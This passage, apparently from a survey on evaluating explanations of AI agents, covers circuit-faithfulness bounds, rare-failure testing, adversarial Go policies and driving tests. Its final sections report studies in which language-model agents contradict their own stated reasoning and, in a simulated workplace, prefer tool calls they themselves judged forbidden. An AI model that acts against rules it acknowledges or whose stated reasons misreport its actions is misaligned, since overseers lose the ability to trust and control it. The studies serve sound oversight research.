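The paper also works out how many samples an evaluator needs to put an upper bound on a percentile. To bound the $p$-th percentile, written as a fraction, draw $n$ independent pairs, sort their divergences from low to high, and take the value at position $\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil$. The margin $\varepsilon$ makes the bound safer but looser. The bound is too low only if at least that many draws fall below the true percentile. Each draw does so with probability $p$, so the binomial distribution gives the chance of failure. Two of the paper's examples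 show the range:

| Percentile | Confidence | Margin ε | Samples needed | Value that serves as the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 | the largest |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 | the 16th largest |

In the first row, the largest of 59 draws falls below the 95th percentile only if all 59 do, which has a probability of $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%. The bound is loose because the largest draw may lie far above the 95th percentile. In the second row, most of the samples are needed only to make the bound tight. The largest of 6,905 draws would bound the 99.9th percentile with the same confidence, but it could be much too high.

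Sampling can bound a percentile because a known share of draws should land above it (5% for the 95th percentile). No such share exists for the maximum, which may depend on a single input that is almost never drawn. If an input has a one-in-ten-million chance of being drawn each time, a million draws have about a 90% chance of missing it, and the divergence on that input could be any size. So 14.64 is only the largest value found, and the true maximum may be higher. Estimating how often such rare failures happen requires other methods.

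The guarantee also requires independent draws, but the freely mixed pairs reused the same 1,000 prompts and 1,000 donors. The researchers suggest treating them as 1,000 independent samples, which gives about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01. For the 99.9th percentile, 1,000 samples are too few, since even the largest has only a 63% chance of exceeding it, so the 10.81 is an estimate without a guarantee. The matched pairs were independent, so the guarantee holds for them, but only for prompts built from the same templates and word lists.

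### Proving a bound

A proof can rule out failures that sampling would miss, like the losing start that the solver found in toy Pong. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply this idea to circuits in small image-recognition networks. They join the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a small region around each example.

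They built circuits by removing one part at a time and keeping each removal only if the circuit still matched the network. When they checked the match on samples, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the final circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. When they required a proof at each step, all the final circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. On one set of small photographs, the average circuit grew from 16.5 to 19.2 filters, but the time needed rose from a quarter of a second to about 50 minutes. Verification programs cannot yet handle the largest models, and the proof covers only the chosen regions, so a bad input could still exist elsewhere.

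### Scores that depend on the replacement

A circuit's score also depends on how the evaluator replaces the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) rescores the indirect-object circuit under several reasonable procedures. It measures the difference between the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) of the right name and the other name, and expresses the circuit's difference as a percentage of the full model's.

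The original study reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues obtained much higher scores when they replaced single connections instead of whole components, and lower ones when they replaced values at every word instead of only at the positions the circuit leaves out. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. Scores also varied between prompts. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Large errors in opposite directions can therefore average out to nearly 100%. Miller and colleagues recommend testing both the average and the worst case.

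The score also depends on the order of calculation. The original study averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt first and then averaging gives a much higher score. Suppose the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The first method gives 4/4.1, or 98%, and the second gives the average of 75% and 1,000%, or about 538%. The first method is a form of weighted fidelity because it weights each prompt's percentage by the model's logit difference, much as an action-gap weight counts states more heavily when the agent has a clear preference.

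No single replacement is correct for every purpose, because the choice helps to define what the circuit has to explain. Zeros remove all the information a component carries, while averages keep whatever is common to all the prompts, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Miller and colleagues recommend zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and averages if that step is taken for granted.

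Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether a faithfulness score can at least pick the better of two circuits. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size found by the same automated search method. They measured each circuit's average KL divergence on 100 prompts and how often it gave the model's answer on 100 different prompts (or, for greater-than, a valid year). Both measures used donors. Across four search methods and four tasks, the circuit with the lower divergence gave worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

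We should expect some disagreement, because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals. The greater-than circuit, for example, gave the model's answer even in its ten worst pairs. The differences in answers were also small, averaging between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points when the measures disagreed. With 100 prompts and three donors for each, one answer changes the result by a third of a point, so many of these reversals depend on a handful of answers.

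Geng and colleagues found larger errors when they kept the answer test the same but used zeros to compute the divergence. For circuits made by altering a published acronym-completion circuit, the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 7.8% to 33.8%. In those pairs, the better-scoring circuit matched the model's answers an average of 25 percentage points less often than the other.

Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the altered surroundings in which the circuit has to run. They selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the intact model's values outside the two circuits. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, so the result shows that a suitable one usually exists, but most restorations may not help. The result still supports their explanation, because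 the circuits did not change.

This is also a reason to be cautious about the worst pairs in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. Five of the ten worst pairs for the indirect-object circuit share one donor, in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden. Some of the mismatch may arise because the circuit receives combinations of signals that would never occur in the intact model.

### One task, several mechanisms

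A circuit can also fail because the inputs used to find it were too narrow. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant was faithful on another. Both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In one task, the prompt states which object is in which box, and the model outputs what a given box contains. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a circuit found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

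Mixing the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a circuit that scores well on a mixture can contain two different mechanisms, and describing it as one would misdescribe both. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition and box questions. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits found separately for each task, although each of those scored close to or below zero on the other task. Most of the single circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits.

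Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a related weakness: replacing a few examples can change the circuit a search finds. They run the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only components that nearly every run includes. If they delete each example with probability 0.9 and require more than 95% agreement, their formula guarantees with high confidence that these components stay in the circuit after any five additions, removals or substitutions. These circuits were smaller and worked better on unusual images, such as corrupted photographs. However, the guarantee covers only which components belong to the circuit and doesn't limit how far the circuit's output can differ from the model's.

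### Simplified models outside their training conditions

Researchers also simplify a model's internal representations to make them readable, then study the simplified model instead of the original. Like a surrogate policy, the simplified model may match the original only on familiar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using small language models trained to close nested brackets correctly. The training sequences had 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep.

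One simplification compressed the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to. When these vectors had just four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified model often differed from it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

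Another simplification produced the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues forced the model to attend only to the bracket with the highest attention score. This version matched the original on both familiar and new patterns, but did slightly better on deeper nesting. An evaluator who tested only new patterns would have wrongly concluded that the simplification was safe outside the training conditions.

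The researchers found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but about as often on Java with deeper nesting. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords, so an average over all characters would have hidden much of it. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

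Current interpretability methods face the same difficulty. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small network that approximates a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that such approximations can contain features and circuits that the original model lacks. They can also miss some that the model has, so finding no circuit for deception in the approximation doesn't show that the model has none.

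*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric explanation of why a dictionary reconstructs a model's activity less accurately when the inputs change, and proposes a repair. The activity varies mainly along certain directions, which change with the kind of input, such as a different language. A dictionary learned from the old inputs then points partly in the wrong directions. Lim and colleagues prove that the average reconstruction error this adds lies between two multiples of the squared distance between the old and new sets of directions.

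Their repair rotates the dictionary towards the new directions, then adjusts it to fit the new activity. In their tests, it did as well as or better than retraining on the new inputs. It needs recordings of the model's activity on the new kind of input, though not labels, so it can't adapt an explanation to conditions nobody has sampled yet.

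## Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Suppose an explanation of an agent is wrong in one kind of state, which makes up one in every 1,000 states the agent meets. An evaluator who compares the explanation with the agent in 200 randomly drawn states has an 82% chance ($0.999^{200}$) of drawing none of that kind, in which case the score won't reflect the error. A percentile bound like those for circuits can also miss the error, unless the percentile is above the 99.9th.

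### How much a clean sample proves

If a failure has probability $p$ in each independent trial, then $n$ trials all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 200 states without a mismatch, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Lowering that upper bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 states. The states also have to be independent, and successive states in an episode are not, so 3,000 frames from one drive along an empty motorway provide little more evidence than a single frame.

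The required sample becomes impractically large when a single failure does great harm. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving, so the car is worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. By the rule above, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without an accident.

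### Drawing rare states more often

Importance sampling, which the first section described as a correction for old logs, also lets an evaluator choose a better source of states on purpose. The evaluator draws rare states more often than they occur, then multiplies each result by the state's true probability $p(s)$ divided by its sampling probability $q(s)$:

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\cdot \text{agreement}(s_i)$$

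Suppose the delivery robot is at the top of the stairs in one state out of 1,000, and the evaluator takes half of a 200-state sample from there. Each stair state then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary state a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If a surrogate policy matches the robot in 98 of the 100 ordinary states but only 20 of the 100 stair states, the estimate is

$$\frac{98 \times 1.998 + 20 \times 0.002}{200} = 97.9\%$$

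With perfect agreement at the stairs, the score would have been 98.0%. Importance sampling estimates the same score as a very large ordinary sample, so the stairs still hardly affect it. But it provides 100 comparisons at the stairs, whereas 200 ordinary draws would provide 0.2 on average, and agreement in those 100 is only 20%. The evaluator has to report that figure separately, or give the stairs more weight for some reason other than their frequency.

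The method requires knowing both probabilities, or at least their ratio, and $q$ must be above zero for every state where a failure could occur. Uesato and colleagues also derive the best $q$ for estimating an agent's failure rate. It multiplies the natural probability of each starting condition by the square root of the chance that the agent fails from there. A start that is 100 times as likely as another to end in failure should therefore come up ten times as often, relative to its natural frequency. Nobody knows these chances in advance, so the evaluator has to estimate them. Poor estimates leave the result correct on average but can make it very noisy. If they understate the risk of some starts, a small sample will often give a failure rate that is too low.

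### Finding failures from an agent's earlier mistakes

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of agent in simulation. One drives a car and fails if it hits a wall. The other keeps a human-like body standing and fails if the body falls. The evaluator controls only how each episode starts, by setting the shape of the track or the position of the joints. After training for 300,000 episodes, a typical standing agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 random test episodes would still have a 6.5% chance of showing no falls.

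A network can't learn to predict failures from records of an agent that almost never fails. The researchers therefore trained theirs on records from earlier in the agent's training, when the agent failed more often. To search for a failure, they drew a batch of possible starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used the predictions to choose $q$.

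| Episodes needed | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random starts (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, risky starts (median) | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The estimates in the last two rows are within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95% confidence. The savings are smaller in those rows because an estimate needs examples of every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure. Guided estimates also help in choosing between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the standing agent, so it gave no reason to prefer one of those 36 to another. The guided estimate led to a version more than three times as reliable.

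These experiments tested agents and did not involve explanations. If a surrogate were fitted to 1,000 ordinary episodes, as in ReShap, the chance that any of them included a fall by the standing agent would be less than 1%. The surrogate might still predict the movement that leads to the fall, if the trouble begins in a state that resembles familiar ones, or it might predict a successful recovery. Comparing the surrogate with the agent from the 33rd start, where the agent falls, would show which it predicts, whereas its average fidelity would not.

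The search depends on the finished agent's failures resembling its earlier ones. In *DREAMTEST* (October 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues show that training records can go out of date. They re-ran 4,547 starts from the training log of an agent that parks a car. The finished agent passed 71 that had ended in failure during training and failed 20 that had ended in success.

Most methods developed since 2018 predict failure directly from an episode's starting state. DreamTest instead uses the training log to learn a model of how whole episodes unfold, including a copy of the agent's policy. It uses this model to play out several imagined episodes from each candidate starting state, then ranks the states by predicted failure. The agent then runs from the most promising ones in the real simulator to check whether it fails.

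With 50 simulator runs, DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in the parking agent, 21.5 in a standing agent and 12.2 in an agent that follows a road. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference for the standing agent was not statistically significant. The finished agents failed on 1.4% to 12.8% of the logged starts, far more often than the falls in the 2018 study, so the results don't show that the method would find a one-in-110,000 failure.

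A high count of failures can also be misleading. In one search on the road-following task, DreamTest produced about 37 failures in 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact repeats of failures already in the log. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had identified a dangerous region so precisely that the search never left it.

DreamTest's copy of the policy is effectively a surrogate, though the researchers use it to find failures, not to explain the agent. On ordinary test episodes, it predicted the agents' actions with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for parking, 0.79 for standing and 0.64 for road-following. Most of those episodes end without a failure, so these averages are weak evidence of how well the copy predicts the actions that lead to one. Xu and colleagues reasonably reply that the copy only has to rank risky starts above safe ones, because the simulator checks the result, but someone who relies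 on a surrogate as an explanation usually has no such check.

### Staging dangerous traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used importance sampling to measure how often an automated car crashes. In their simulated traffic, the surrounding vehicles normally follow patterns learned from human drivers. At selected moments, a trained network raises the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The weight of a test drive is the product, over all its time steps, of how likely the vehicles' manoeuvres were in normal traffic divided by how likely they were in the test:

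$$W = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $u_k$ is what the surrounding vehicles do at step $k$, and $s_k$ is the traffic situation at that moment.

On a two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the staged 400-metre drives. In normal traffic it crashed once per 6.3 million drives, so the staged rate was about 20,000 times higher, and each staged crash had to count, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. With these weights, the staged tests gave the same rate for each type of crash as normal traffic, within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the overall crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 staged drives, compared with 190 million in normal traffic.

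Making the traffic more dangerous did not always improve the test. In one variant, the staged crash rate rose steadily during training, but the weighted estimate came out too low. Presumably the network had learned to stage a few kinds of crash very often and others hardly ever.

The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision, instead of an estimated 25 million and 21 million. But they varied only the traffic and the road layout, so the estimate leaves out crashes with other causes, such as snow or a missing road sign, however many drives it includes.

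Feng and colleagues tested the car, not an explanation of it. In one crash from a related experiment, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake. This gave a second vehicle room to change lanes 2.8 seconds later and cause the collision. An explanation fitted to ordinary driving might be that the car brakes when someone cuts in. That would be true here too, but no one could predict the crash from it.

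*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends this work to adaptive test environments, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that learned tests can expose a vehicle's failures.

In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (September 2026), Wu, Wei and colleagues point out that many recorded scenes offer little chance of danger, so they change the scene in which the test begins. In a large set of driving recordings from Waymo, the recording car never moves in 20% of cases, and in 30% nobody else is within ten metres at the start. Their method, AdvScene, first learns to generate realistic scenes. It then learns from simulated outcomes where to place one extra vehicle, which drives normally, and what destination to give it so that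 the car under test is likely to get into trouble.

Across 12 combinations of driving policies, the tested car caused a collision in 0.97% of these scenes, compared with 0.15% of recorded ones. It came within three seconds of a collision in 5.6%, up from 1.3%. Some of this increase came from requiring the tested car to travel at least 25 metres, which raised the two rates to 0.38% and 3.6% before any training on dangerous outcomes. Wu and colleagues don't weight the results by how likely each scene is, so 0.97% measures how well the search works, not how often the car would crash on real roads.

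They also report that scenes found for one driving policy don't transfer to others. Their study tests only driving policies, but the result matters for explanations because a surrogate is also a policy. A scene that makes the surrogate crash may not make the agent crash, and vice versa. To find out whether an explanation covers an agent's failures, an evaluator should therefore search for scenes where the agent itself fails, then check what the explanation predicts there.

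### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Some failures are rare only because nobody has tried to cause them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet amateurs could beat the opponent. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

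According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo had many chances to save the ring but did not recognise the danger. Any method that selects critical states using KataGo's own estimates would therefore probably have missed these positions. The researchers tested the program, not an explanation of it. An explanation fitted to KataGo's ordinary games could have described its strong play accurately without revealing that it misjudges rings, since those games presumably contain few rings.

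KataGo's developer later began a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the retrained program never lost to the original attacker but lost to newly trained ones. Deeper search helped but did not solve the problem. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that one new attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, and 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions per move. Repeated rounds of attack and defence also failed to solve the problem, as did a different network design.

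Most of the new attacks still used rings, with differences in shape and size that a human player would find trivial. KataGo's defense against one kind of ring did not work against the next. An evaluator who checks an explanation on a few rings can't assume it holds for the rest, even if they all look like one kind of state.

### Rare, unreachable and unfamiliar states

A state can be missing from a sample for three different reasons, and each calls for a different response:

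| State | Example for the delivery robot | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rare: it occurs, but seldom | Standing at the top of the stairs in its usual building | Draw it more often |
| Unreachable: nothing the agent or its surroundings can do leads there | Standing inside a solid wall | Leave it out |
| Unfamiliar: it differs from the states used in training | Standing in a corridor of a new building | Collect or simulate states from the new conditions |

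Unfamiliar states are not always rare. Once the robot moves to the new building, every state it meets may be unfamiliar. Uesato and colleagues searched only among starting conditions from the training distribution, so their method finds rare failures but does not test unfamiliar conditions. The ring positions in Go are unfamiliar to KataGo and rare in ordinary games, but an opponent can reach them at will through legal moves.

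Unreachable states are a practical problem when generating test cases. AdvScene rejects a scene if the added vehicle starts or is due to finish off the road, overlaps another vehicle, or hits the tested car within the first second. Wu and colleagues compared it with SceneControl, an earlier method that they guided with fixed rules for placing the extra vehicle close to the tested car. SceneControl produced collisions in 9.1% of scenes, against 4.2% for AdvScene, but the tested car was at fault in only about a tenth of SceneControl's collisions. Vehicles in SceneControl's scenes also overlapped at the start nearly twice as often. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the drop in driving performance to implausible scenes. An explanation that fails in such scenes may still be faithful.

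Frost and colleagues steered their agent with a scripted guide that made only valid moves, so every state they showed people was reachable. They expect this to help when an agent starts somewhere new, or when a change in the environment affects only a few states. It is unlikely to help if the new starting point was unreachable in the original environment, or if the agent's actions now have different effects everywhere.

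Showing people the right states does not ensure that they draw the right conclusion. The demonstrations helped on only one of the two tasks, recognising the agent's behaviour in a new room. When people had to predict whether an agent would succeed from a given starting point, those who had seen it in less familiar places were right 69% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw critical states and 63% for those who saw random recordings. These differences were not significant. Each of the two agents in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so answering "fail" every time would have been right about 75% of the time if the questions covered the rooms evenly.

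### Whether rarity should add weight

A reasonable objection to all this searching is that a policy's behaviour matters only where the policy goes. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from May of that year, build this view into a definition. They want separate training runs of the same algorithm to produce agents that behave alike, and they measure the difference between two resulting policies as

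$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\left[D\big(\pi^{(1)}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi^{(2)}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ is a measure of how far apart the action probabilities are, and $\mu$ is the average visit distribution of the policies that the algorithm produces. The policies need to agree only in the states they are likely to visit. A state that none of them reaches has no effect on the score, and a one-in-1,000 state has a thousandth of the total weight.

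Hussing and colleagues are similarly wary of extreme actions. Their theory uses the largest gap between two estimates of an action's value, over all possible actions. In practice, they sample actions from the current policy and summarize the gaps with a high value rather than the largest one. Value estimates are unreliable for actions an agent hardly ever takes, so the largest gap may only reflect an error in the estimates. Grushin and colleagues avoided an agent's lowest-rated action for a similar reason.

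They compare policies with each other and don't evaluate explanations, but their definition also suits explanations of an agent that works in stable conditions. If the robot will stay in its usual building, its behavior in a flooded one matters little, and a surrogate isn't worse for getting that behavior wrong.

Rarity is also hard to define precisely enough to use as a weight. A CartPole state consists of four continuous numbers, so exactly the same state may never occur twice, and frequency is meaningful only for groups of states. Suppose an evaluator divides the robot's states into corridors, doorways and stairs, and weights each state by one over the frequency of its group. Each group then has a third of the total weight. If the evaluator splits the corridors into ten types, the stairs' share falls to a twelfth, although neither the robot nor the explanation has changed. If the sample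 contains only one stair state, the stairs' entire contribution depends on that single comparison.

It is better to use rarity to decide where to sample more states. An evaluator can take a fixed number of states from each group, even with a deployed agent. This gives a usable estimate of agreement at the stairs without implying that stairs matter more than doorways. The weight should then depend on what happens if the explanation is wrong there. A state in which the robot chooses between two equally good routes needs little weight, however rare it is.

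The argument for weighting states by how often the agent visits them is weakest when those frequencies can change. Ring positions were rare in KataGo's ordinary games and seemed hardly to matter, until an opponent began to produce them in almost every game. In such cases, the visit distribution has to include the states an opponent could bring about, or those the agent will meet in a new building, and the agent's past record is a poor guide to either.

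## Stated reasons of language-model agents

A language-model agent's state is its context, which contains its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier actions. The context can run to many thousands of words, so a state is even less likely to repeat exactly than in CartPole. But a language-model agent can explain itself in words. Most current models write out working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and many also give reasons in the answer. Evaluators can compare this text with what the agent does and, with more difficulty, with what led it to act.

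### What can replace action values

A language model produces probabilities for the next word, but usually no estimate of the return each action would bring. Researchers can sometimes infer one from the agent's choices. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did this for the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, using 3,194 moves in a text version of a small maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. They assumed that the more the agent values the state a move leads to, the more likely it is to make that move:

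$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{g(T(s,a))}}{\sum_{a'} e^{g(T(s,a'))}}$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $g$ is the value of a state, fitted to the agent's moves. The regret of a move is the highest $g$ among the reachable states minus the $g$ of the state the move leads to.

The fitted values predicted only 45.2% of held-out moves that the agent made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Weights computed from them would be very noisy and, like other weights based on an agent's own values, could miss dangers the agent has not learned. The method also requires knowing where every action leads, which is rarely possible outside a maze. Sampling several actions and measuring how much they differ, as DIVER does for robots, avoids this requirement but measures how hesitant the agent is rather than how much harm its actions could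 do.

A more practical substitute is to classify the actions themselves. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents fail when they use software tools, uses "consequential" for tool calls that change an application's state or have effects outside it. The study tests agents rather than explanations, and finds that agents may look up relevant information and then act without decisive support for the action.

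For weighting, this category is too broad, because editing a draft and deleting the only copy of a file both change an application's state. Two further questions separate such cases:

| Action of an office agent | Can someone undo it? | Does it affect anyone but the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft reply | Yes | No |
| Move a shared meeting | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the user's only copy of some notes | No | No |
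| Send a reply to a client | No | Yes |

Someone still has to turn the answers into numbers, but the scale is a harm weight because it doesn't depend on the agent's reward. The questions apply to actions, and an agent with a delete command can delete something in almost every state, so labelling each state by its worst available action would give nearly all states the same weight. It is better to label both the action the agent takes and the one its stated reasons predict, and to use the more serious label. If the agent writes that it will archive a folder and then deletes it, the mismatch gets the full weight of a deletion.

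A third possible substitute is whether the task is hard enough to need written reasoning. A model that can't work out an answer without writing has to do some of the work in the text, so the text should be more informative. But difficulty affects how complete the stated reasons are likely to be, and isn't directly related to how serious an error would be. Giving hard tasks more weight would raise the score by favouring the states where the explanation is expected to do well. An evaluator should instead report results for easy and hard tasks separately.

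### From reasoning to conclusion to action in poker

Stated reasons can fail because the agent's conclusion doesn't follow from its reasoning or because its action doesn't follow from its conclusion. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured both steps in Texas Hold'em poker, where a simple calculation gives a reference action for every decision.

The calculation compares the player's equity, which is the chance of winning the pot, with the price of staying in, known as the pot odds:

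$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{call}}{\text{pot} + \text{call}}$$

If the pot holds 50 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167, which is the chance of winning at which calling breaks even. The rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Wang estimated the true equity from 500 simulations per decision.

To test the second step, some prompts told the agent to reason, state its decision on a labelled line and then give the action in a machine-readable form. Wang compared the action with the labelled decision, and also with a conclusion that a simple program extracted from the free text:

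| Model | Mismatch, labelled decision | Mismatch, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | not measurable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 22.0% |

The program searched for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one. Poker reasoning often covers several options before the conclusion, so the program frequently picked the wrong phrase. For Haiku, it found a conclusion in only 51% of responses. The 22% to 26% therefore comes mostly from the program misreading the explanations.

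The low rates are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. The agent writes its decision just before its action, so agreement between the two may show little more than that it can repeat itself. DeepSeek's rate also excludes the 38% of responses that contained no labelled decision.

For the first step, Wang had the agents write down their estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and their decision. Haiku's decision matched the reference action in 62.1% of 1,928 cases. Of the 653 errors Wang could classify, 37.8% had an equity estimate that was off by more than 0.15, and 28.8% were close calls. In the other 33.4% (218 cases), the inputs were plausible but the decision contradicted the rule Haiku had just written. In one, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, which requires a raise, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Such contradictions made up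 only 8.4% of DeepSeek's classifiable errors.

Almost all of Haiku's contradictions (99.5%) were in the cautious direction. Wang attributes this to hedging. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced contradictions from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, which gives this explanation some support. But the 99.5% also depends on how often the rule requires a raise, since every other action is more cautious than raising. When staying in costs nothing, the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with almost any hand, so even an agent that broke the rule at random would mostly do so in the cautious direction.

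The prompt also supplied the rule word for word, so the contradictions show that a rule the agent was told to write down doesn't always determine its decision. The remark about marginal strength may be closer to the real reason. If so, the agent's full text is more faithful than its labelled lines.

Wang counted every contradiction equally, whether it involved 10 chips or the whole stack of 10,000, although the figures needed to weight them by the money at stake are available. If Haiku had folded the hand above, it would have given up an expected 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips, ignoring later betting. With a pot of 5,000 and a call of 1,000, the pot odds are the same but the expected loss would be 1,520 chips. The demonstration program released with the paper shows human players the expected cost of each deviation from the reference action. The same calculation could show whether the 0.7% of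 mismatches occurred in small pots or large ones.

Even when an agent's conclusion matches its action, the match also doesn't show how much of the reasoning contributed to the decision. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their maze agent's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. Where the text announced a decision, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). Much of the later text may therefore justify a choice already made. The text still affects the agent's choices, because when the researchers gave it reasoning copied from a different decision, its forced choices followed the copied text.

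### Judging an action unsafe and still preferring it

Poker agents nearly always acted on the decision they had just written. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement between judgment and action when they asked for the two separately. They placed three open-weight models in a simulated workplace with rules about software repositories, data and access rights. In each scenario, one tool call was technically possible but against the rules. They asked the model in one prompt whether to allow or block the call, and in another to choose its next action.

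| Model | Correctly judged "block" but preferred the forbidden call |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 60 scenarios |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 35 of 60 |
| Gemma3-27B | 60 of 60 |

As a prediction of what the agent will do, the judgment was right in at most 44, 25 and none of the scenarios. However, the models did not carry out any actions; Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the candidate tool calls. The 60 scenarios are also variations on only three kinds of rule, so Gemma's result is less general than it looks.

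To find the cause, the researchers tested whether the model loses track of the rule when it chooses an action. They trained a simple classifier to recognise forbidden calls from the model's internal activity during the judgment, then applied it unchanged to the activity during the choice of action. It still worked fairly well. Given one forbidden and one permitted case, it would rank them correctly 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the model.

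The information was available but had little influence on the action. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity in the direction that makes "block" more likely, the judgment changed strongly but the preferred action hardly changed. At the standard strength, the effect on the action was between 1.0% and 3.6% of the effect of a push designed to change the action.

By contrast, writing the word BLOCK into the action prompt strongly reduced the preference for the forbidden call in all three models. This may help explain the difference from poker, where the agent's decision is already in the context when it acts. A judgment from a separate prompt is therefore weaker evidence about the action than one the agent writes just before acting.

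In every scenario in the main test, the agent could take a forbidden action. A random sample of office work would contain few such states, so the average could look good even for Gemma. Here the written rules, not the agent's values, determine which states the evaluator examines.

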